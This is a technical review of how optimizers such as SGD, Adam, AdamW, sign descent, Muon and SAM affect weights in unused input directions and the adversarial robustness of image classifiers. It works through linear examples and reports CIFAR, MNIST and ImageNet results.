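Much recent work on optimizers concerns "spectral bias", which most commonly means that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The term usually does not refer to the frequencies in a classifier's input. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) studies networks that represent a single signal, such as an image, as a function from position to value. It reports that Adam, AdamW and Muon all fit the signal's low frequencies quickly, while the high frequencies lag by orders of magnitude. It attributes the lag to these optimizers not using information about the curvature of the loss, and proposes an optimizer that does.

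How fast a function varies doesn't determine which image frequencies it responds to. A linear model whose weights form a fine checkerboard responds only to the highest image frequency, but its output changes at a constant rate, so it counts as slowly varying. A model that computes the sine of 100 times the average brightness uses only the lowest image frequency and varies very rapidly. Learning slowly varying functions first therefore doesn't protect a network from noise in high image frequencies.

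(The word "adaptive" can mislead in the same way. A 2024 comparison of SGD with adaptive random Fourier features concerns a method that adapts the frequencies inside a network, not one that rescales the step of each weight.)

In other papers, "spectral" refers to the principal directions of the data or of a weight matrix. This meaning is closer to the topic of this report, since the weakest principal directions of the data are its low-variance directions. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* found that Muon learns the principal components of the data more evenly than Signum, which is sign descent with momentum. The paper presents this as a way to somewhat reduce the preference for strong components.

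*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) analyses matrix factorization, in which a model learns a matrix as a product of several others. Training such a product tends to suppress weak components, and the paper finds that how strongly it does so depends on the optimizer and the stage of training. Adam's ε also matters because it determines when step normalization stops governing progress, so changing ε can alter how strongly small components are suppressed even if the optimizer stays the same.

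The same analysis found that an optimizer such as Muon can quickly both learn weak components and remove components that the data do not support. If this also holds for classifiers, it could help explain why Muon networks withstand corrupted images better than the linear account predicts. An optimizer that speeds up learning in weak directions would then be fragile only if it also left unsupported weight in place, as sign descent does in the three-frequency problem. But the result depends on assumptions about how the matrices are balanced and aligned, and the paper studies neither image frequencies nor robustness to noise.

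Clean test error wouldn't reveal differences of this kind. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) makes this point about financial time series, where the signal is weak and many functions fit almost equally well. On such data, different optimizers can learn different functions even when their test errors are statistically indistinguishable.

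## Training that penalizes weight in unused directions

Ordinary training does not determine every weight, so the final values of some weights depend on the optimizer. An objective that determines every weight should therefore lead different optimizers to similar solutions. It usually does in linear models, with some exceptions for sign descent and AdamW. In networks, the best-studied objective of this kind is adversarial training, and clear differences between optimizers remain under it.

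### Starting at zero and penalizing large weights

Ma and colleagues suggest two remedies for their linear model: starting the weights at exactly zero, and adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss. In the three-frequency problem, starting at zero was enough for GD but not for sign descent. It also doesn't work for a whole network. Each hidden layer's gradient contains the weights of later layers as factors, so if all weights start at zero, the hidden layers' gradients are zero and the network never learns.

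The penalty adds ½μ‖w‖² to the loss, where μ is a small positive number. In the three-frequency problem, the loss now depends on the alternation weight, and it has a single minimizer:

wᵢ = λᵢ wᵢ\* / (λᵢ + μ)

With μ = 0.0001, this gives a brightness weight of 4.95, a slope weight of 9.62 and an alternation weight of 0. Ma and colleagues point out that such a penalty can bias the solution, and here it shrinks the slope weight by about 4%. The clean loss is still only 0.0002, compared with 0.25 before training.

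Sign descent with very small steps reaches the same point as GD, because it lowers the loss at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and for this smooth loss that sum is zero only at the minimizer. With larger steps it can stall before reaching the minimizer. At a learning rate of 0.01, it can end up jumping back and forth between two points, with all three pixel gradients positive at one and negative at the other. These jumps change only the brightness weight, so the alternation weight can stay as far as 0.8 from zero. Dividing the learning rate by ten also divides this error by ten.

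GD has a different problem, which is speed. Each step multiplies the alternation weight by 1 − ημ, so halving a stray starting weight takes about 693,000 steps with η = 0.01 and about 138 with η = 50, which is still stable on this problem.

### Noise on the training inputs

Adding fresh Gaussian noise to every training input has the same effect on a linear model. If the noise n has variance σ² in every coordinate, the average loss on an example is

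½ (w·x − y)² + ½ σ² ‖w‖²

because the noise adds a variance of σ²‖w‖² to the output. Noise of variance σ² is therefore equivalent to a penalty with μ = σ². A standard deviation of 0.01 gives the penalty used above. The noise also gives every input direction some variance, so no direction is unused any more.

At the minimizer, a direction with input variance λ keeps the share λ/(λ + σ²) of its true weight, so noise of variance σ² suppresses weights most in low-variance directions. In CIFAR-100 images, the highest-frequency components have a typical size of 0.02 or less, or a variance of at most 0.0004. Training a linear model with noise of variance 0.007, the strongest used in the CIFAR-100 tests, would leave these components with at most about 5% of their true weight. This helps if the weight is stray but reduces accuracy if the direction carries information.

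The equivalence is only approximate for a network, and it requires noise small enough that the network responds almost linearly to it. Ma and colleagues did not train their networks with weight decay or input noise, so their experiments don't show whether either would have closed the gap between SGD and Adam.

### Why AdamW's weight decay is different

For GD, a penalty in the loss and weight decay are the same thing. The penalty adds μw to the gradient, so the step is

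w ← w − η (g + μw) = (1 − ημ) w − η g

In an adaptive method they differ. If the penalty is in the loss, the optimizer also divides its gradient by the running size of past gradients. AdamW keeps the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights separately. With sign descent standing in for Adam, the rule is

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η sign(g)

where λ is the decay setting.

The earlier example, with input (2, 1) and correct output 5, shows how much this matters. Suppose training starts at the weights (3, −1), which already fit exactly. With a penalty or decay setting of 0.01 and a small enough learning rate, the final weights are as follows.

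| Training | Final weights | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GD or sign descent, no penalty | (3, −1) | 3.16 |
| GD, penalty in the loss or separate decay | (2.00, 1.00) | 2.23 |
| Sign descent, penalty in the loss | (2.00, 1.00) | 2.23 |
| Sign descent, separate decay | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 |

With separate decay, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so its two entries have the same sign. Each sign step therefore changes both weights equally, while the decay shrinks the difference between them by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step. The difference goes to zero and the sign steps keep the output near 5, so the result is the exact fit whose largest weight is smallest. With the penalty in the loss, the gradient is the prediction error times (2, 1) plus μw. Once the error is tiny, the μw term can give the two entries opposite signs, and the weights move in opposite directions until they reach GD's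 solution.

Separate decay also limits the size of each weight. A sign step adds at most η, so a weight can't grow beyond 1/λ, where the decay removes as much as the step adds. Xie and Li derived this limit on the largest weight for AdamW. At λ = 0.01 the limit is 100, far above any weight in this example, so the limit has no effect here.

AdamW can therefore remove arbitrary starting weight and still end outside the span of the data. Its decay pulls towards equal weights, which, as with sign descent on separable data, are not the best protection against L2 attacks.

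### Adversarial training in least squares

Adversarial training fits the model to inputs that an attacker has changed within a budget e. In a linear model, as before, the worst L2 attack raises the size of the prediction error on an example from |r| to |r| + e‖w‖. Summing half the squares over n examples gives the loss that Khoury analyses:

½ Σ rᵢ² + e ‖w‖ Σ |rᵢ| + ½ n e² ‖w‖²

The last term is a squared-weight penalty. The middle term has no counterpart in ordinary regression, and it isn't convex by itself, because it is zero at w = 0 and at every exact fit but positive in between. The whole loss is still convex, because it is the maximum over attacks of ordinary squared errors. Each of these is convex in w, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

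Any nonzero component of w orthogonal to the training inputs leaves every error rᵢ unchanged but increases ‖w‖, so it raises this loss. Every minimizer therefore has zero weight in these unused directions, whatever the starting point.

Khoury proved that, for labels of +1 and −1, there is only one minimizer for almost every budget e. There can be more than one only if the model can fit the data exactly and e equals one divided by the length of the shortest exact fit. If an exact fit v has length 1/e, scaling it down to tv, with t between 0 and 1, gives an error of size 1 − t on every example. The attack adds e × t/e = t, so the worst-case error is 1 for every t and the loss is constant along the line. If the shortest exact fit is shorter than 1/e, all such lines lie outside the span, where there can be no minimizer. If it is longer than 1/e, there are no such lines. A line lies inside the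 span only when the two lengths are equal, and then the minimizer may not be unique.

(Khoury's theorem counts at most two such lines. That is correct if there is only one unused direction. With more, there is a line for every exact fit of length 1/e, and there are infinitely many of those. The extra lines are also outside the span, so the minimizer is still unique.)

In the counterexample of Wilson and colleagues with 60 positive and 40 negative examples, the minimizer depends on the budget as follows.

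| Budget | What adversarial training finds |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.82 | The shortest exact fit, which is GD's solution under ordinary training |
| 0.82 to 1.05 | Weights in the span that no longer fit every example exactly, starting with the negative ones |
| Above 1.05 | All weights zero |

The first threshold comes from another of Khoury's theorems and depends on the balance between the classes. With large, equally sized classes, the shortest exact fit is the solution for budgets up to about 1, but the limit drops to about 0.2 when there are nine times as many positive as negative examples. Khoury concludes that adversarial training often does not produce the largest-margin solution.

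With adversarial training at budgets below 0.82, an adaptive method that finds the minimizer would match GD's L2 tolerances of 1.01 and 0.96, up from 0.185 under ordinary training. Like GD, adversarial training still can't reach the weight vector that uses only the label feature.

### Which optimizers find the minimizer

Khoury's corollary covers any optimizer guaranteed to find the minimum of every strictly convex function, including functions with kinks. Sign descent has no such guarantee, and the adversarial loss has a kink at every exact fit.

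With an L2 budget of 0.5, the earlier example with input (2, 1) and correct output 5 has a unique minimizer, the weights (2, 1). Sign descent starting at zero raises both weights equally until they reach (1.67, 1.67). There the gradient is proportional to (−1.65, −0.65) just below the exact fit and to (2.35, 1.35) just above it. Both entries always have the same sign, so sign descent steps back and forth across the fit without changing the difference between the weights. A smaller learning rate shortens the steps but doesn't move the weights towards (2, 1).

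The squared-weight penalty doesn't cause this problem because the ordinary gradient shrinks to zero near the exact fit, so even a weak penalty eventually determines the signs. Under adversarial training, the gradient stays large on both sides of the fit.

RMSprop avoids the trap if its running average is long, because it then divides the gradients on both sides of the kink by nearly the same number. The gradients partly cancel, and the weights drift towards (2, 1). Hinton described the same benefit of averaging for lopsided gradient noise. Adam's denominator works the same way, so sign descent is a poor stand-in for either method here, even though it predicts their drift well in the three-frequency problem.

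### L-infinity budgets

The uniqueness theorem covers only L2 attacks. Under an L-infinity budget, the worst-case error is |r| + e Σ|wⱼ|, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. Khoury expects this loss to be convex too, but thinks its minimizer is unlikely to be unique or to lie in the span of the data.

Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values does not always remove weight in unused directions. With input (1, 1) and correct output 1, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both fit exactly and have the same sum of absolute values, so their losses are equal. With input (2, 1) and correct output 5, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values is (2.5, 0), which lies outside the span of the input.

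In the three-frequency problem, the exact fit most robust to L-infinity attacks is the one whose pixel weights have the smallest absolute sum, and it puts a weight of about +3.5 on the unused alternation frequency. Its pixel weights are (11.4, 0, −2.7), with an absolute sum of 14.1, compared with 17.0 for GD's solution and 20.5 for sign descent's. Sign descent does worse than GD because its alternation weight moves in the wrong direction, to −4.3. Penalizing unused weight and training against L-infinity attacks are therefore different remedies, although both make a model less sensitive to small changes.

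### Khoury's adversarially trained networks

Khoury then tested whether adversarial training removes the differences between optimizers in networks. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 architectures and the five optimizers were the same as under ordinary training. Adversarial training changed each image in many small steps that raised the loss, while keeping the total change within a budget. The L-infinity budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the L2 budgets were 1.5 on MNIST and 30/255 on CIFAR-10.

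The table uses the same score as before, and its last row gives the spread for the ordinarily trained networks.

| Optimizer | MNIST, L-infinity | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Adam | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| RMSprop | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| AdaGrad | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
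| Best minus worst | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Best minus worst, ordinary training | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

All the scores rose, most by a lot. On MNIST, the spread between optimizers fell by about half under L-infinity attacks and by less under L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the spread didn't change, although it is now small relative to the scores. Khoury's statement that adversarial training lessens dependence on the optimizer therefore holds for CIFAR-10 only in this relative sense.

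The optimizers' ranking also became more consistent across columns. SGD or SGD with momentum now has the best score in all four, up from two, though it ties with RMSprop in one. AdaGrad is last or tied for last in every column.

The gaps can be large at a single attack size. Under L-infinity attacks of size 0.3 on MNIST, the SGD network classified 91.5% of images correctly and the AdaGrad network 83.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SGD with momentum reached 45% and RMSprop 34%. Khoury reports smaller differences for L2 training, the case the theorem covers.

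Adversarial training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, so Khoury tuned it less thoroughly, trying only a subset of the settings. The tuning used 62 networks, about three for each combination of optimizer, dataset and attack type, so a gap of 0.02 could easily come from an untested learning rate.

The theorem also doesn't extend to networks. Khoury notes that even in a network of just two linear layers, where the worst attack has the same formula, the length of the combined weights is a highly non-convex function of the separate layers. An optimizer can then reach different solutions even when the adversarial loss constrains every input direction.

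### SGD, AdamW and Muon

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* repeats the comparison with newer optimizers and larger networks. It trains two kinds of convolutional network and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, attacking each batch with a ten-step method that adapts its step size. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 8/255, for networks trained against such attacks. Each entry comes from the checkpoint that did best on validation images.

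| Network | SGD, clean / attacked | AdamW, clean / attacked | Muon, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 / 45.8 | 65.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0 / 41.1 | 73.4 / 42.6 | 82.1 / 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 12.1 | 60.7 / 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2 / 34.3 | 17.0 / 12.9 | 60.4 / 31.8 |

On PreActResNet-18, AdamW's accuracy under attack is 6 points below SGD's, but its clean accuracy is 13 points below. In ordinary training, by contrast, Adam networks matched SGD on clean images. Of the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, the AdamW network still classifies 61% correctly under attack, and the SGD network 58%. AdamW's share is also higher on both WideResNets. This comparison somewhat favors AdamW, because a less accurate network tends to get mainly the easy images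 right, and those are probably also harder to attack. Still, most of AdamW's deficit on PreActResNet-18 comes from poor training on the task as a whole, which stray weight in unused directions would not cause.

Poor tuning is a likely cause. The study gives an initial learning rate of 1.0 for all the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and no separate value for AdamW. At that rate AdamW would change each weight by up to about 1 per step, so the runs presumably used a smaller rate, but the paper reports neither that rate nor a search for it. In a side experiment on PreActResNet-18, all three optimizers used a learning rate of 0.01, which is 20 to 50 times the rates that Ma and colleagues selected for Adam. For the larger transformer, the study used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay setting of 0.02 to try to stabilize AdamW, but its clean accuracy stayed below 20%.

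The ranking also depends on when training stops. Accuracy under attack often peaks and then falls as training continues, a pattern known as robust overfitting. By the last epoch on PreActResNet-18, accuracy under attack had dropped to 41.7% with SGD and 38.6% with AdamW, but only to 43.7% with Muon, which put Muon first.

The ImageNet test trained a 50-layer network against a mix of L-infinity and L1 attacks (an L1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes). SGD started at a learning rate of 1.0, while Muon and AdamW needed 0.0001. On 2,000 validation images, the results were:

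| Optimizer | Clean, best checkpoint | L-infinity attack, best checkpoint | L-infinity attack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 56.0 | 22.2 | 8.4 |
| AdamW | 42.4 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Muon | 48.4 | 19.0 | 9.3 |

SGD leads at the best checkpoint, but all three are within about two points of each other by the last epoch. The paper attributes Muon's deficit to limited tuning and does not treat the result as evidence against using Muon at this scale.

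### Bounds on Muon's weights

The study also offers a theoretical reason for Muon's stability. Each Muon step adds a matrix whose largest singular value is about η, and weight decay shrinks the weights by the fraction ηλ. The largest singular value of a weight matrix therefore can't grow beyond about 1/λ, which is also the limit on single weights under sign descent with separate decay. With λ = 0.0005 and some allowance for Muon's approximations, the limit is about 2,200.

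The measured values lay between about 1 and 55 for all three optimizers, so the limit never had any effect. It also doesn't separate Muon from AdamW, though the paper claims it does. Adam's ratio of averaged gradient to root-mean-square gradient never exceeds about 7.3 at the usual settings, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With weight decay λ, no AdamW weight can exceed 7.3/λ, so AdamW's matrices are bounded too.

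On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest singular values of the three optimizers and the lowest accuracy under attack. This conflicts with Ma and colleagues' idea that smaller norms explain better robustness, at least when the networks also differ in clean accuracy. AdamW's layers also stretched different directions much more unevenly. The ratio of a layer's largest to smallest singular value averaged about 5 for SGD and Muon, but rose to about 50 for AdamW within 30 epochs. The study suggests that even stretching may matter more for robustness than the overall size of the singular values, though it shows only a correlation.

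Muon also treats unused directions differently from sign descent, which may help explain its results. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is a sum of error signals multiplied by the layer's inputs, so each row of the gradient lies in the span of those inputs. Muon changes the gradient's singular values but keeps its rows in that span. For a linear model with one output, Muon's step is the gradient scaled to a fixed length. On the three-frequency problem, Muon would therefore never move the alternation weight, and adding weight decay would shrink that weight to zero.

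Muon speeds up learning in weak directions that have some variance, but less than its ideal form would. The version in this study repeats the update X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX a few times, and each repetition multiplies a very small singular value by about 1.5. Five repetitions multiply it by about 7.6, so a component a thousand times weaker than the strongest stays much weaker. Adam's division by each weight's gradient size has no such limit until ε dominates the denominator. Whether this difference explains why Muon's networks hold up better than AdamW's is untested.

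### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At every step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Ma and colleagues discuss SAM because Wei, Zhu and Zhang showed in 2023 that minimizing its loss can produce robust linear classifiers without any attacks during training.

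In linear regression, SAM doesn't constrain unused weight. For one example, the worst change to the weights gives the loss

½ (|r| + ρ ‖x‖)²

while the worst change to the input gives ½(|r| + e‖w‖)². The penalty under SAM depends on the length of the input instead of the length of the weights. The same holds for a whole dataset, where all exact fits have equal sharpness-aware loss, so SAM has no reason to prefer a short one. In the three-frequency problem, GD with SAM leaves the alternation weight at its starting value. Sign descent with SAM still drifts, because the gradient still lies in the plane of the data and its signs do not.

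SAM does change how fast the model learns each direction. With the squared-error loss, GD reduces the error along a direction of variance λ at a rate proportional to λ. With SAM the rate is proportional to

λ + ρλ²/‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.01 and both weights are off by 1. With ρ = 0.05, SAM speeds up the strong direction by 5% and the weak one by 0.05%. Once the gradient has shrunk to a length of 0.05, the speed-ups are 100% and 1%. SAM thus favours strong directions even more than GD does, which is the opposite of what the adaptive methods do. If training stops before it has fitted the weak directions, less weight ends up there. That fits the result of Wei, Zhu and Zhang, although theirs concerns classification.

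SAM's results under adversarial training are mixed. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* compares SAM with Muon on two of its CIFAR-10 networks. On WideResNet-34-10, trained against L-infinity attacks, SAM reached 46.1% accuracy under attack, just below Muon and above SGD. On ViT-B, it reached 28.1%, below both Muon and SGD.

SAM did best when WideResNet-34-10 was trained against a mix of L-infinity and L1 attacks. The table shows the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every type of attack in the test.

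| Optimizer | Best checkpoint | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Muon | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| SGD | 37.7 | 31.4 |

By the end of training, SAM had lost almost nothing, whereas SGD had lost six points. SAM computes two gradients per weight update, but it took only 12% longer than Muon in one comparison, probably because the ten-step attack on each batch takes up most of the training time. None of these runs tests SAM with both Adam and SGD steps, so they don't show whether the choice between Adam and SGD matters less when SAM is used.
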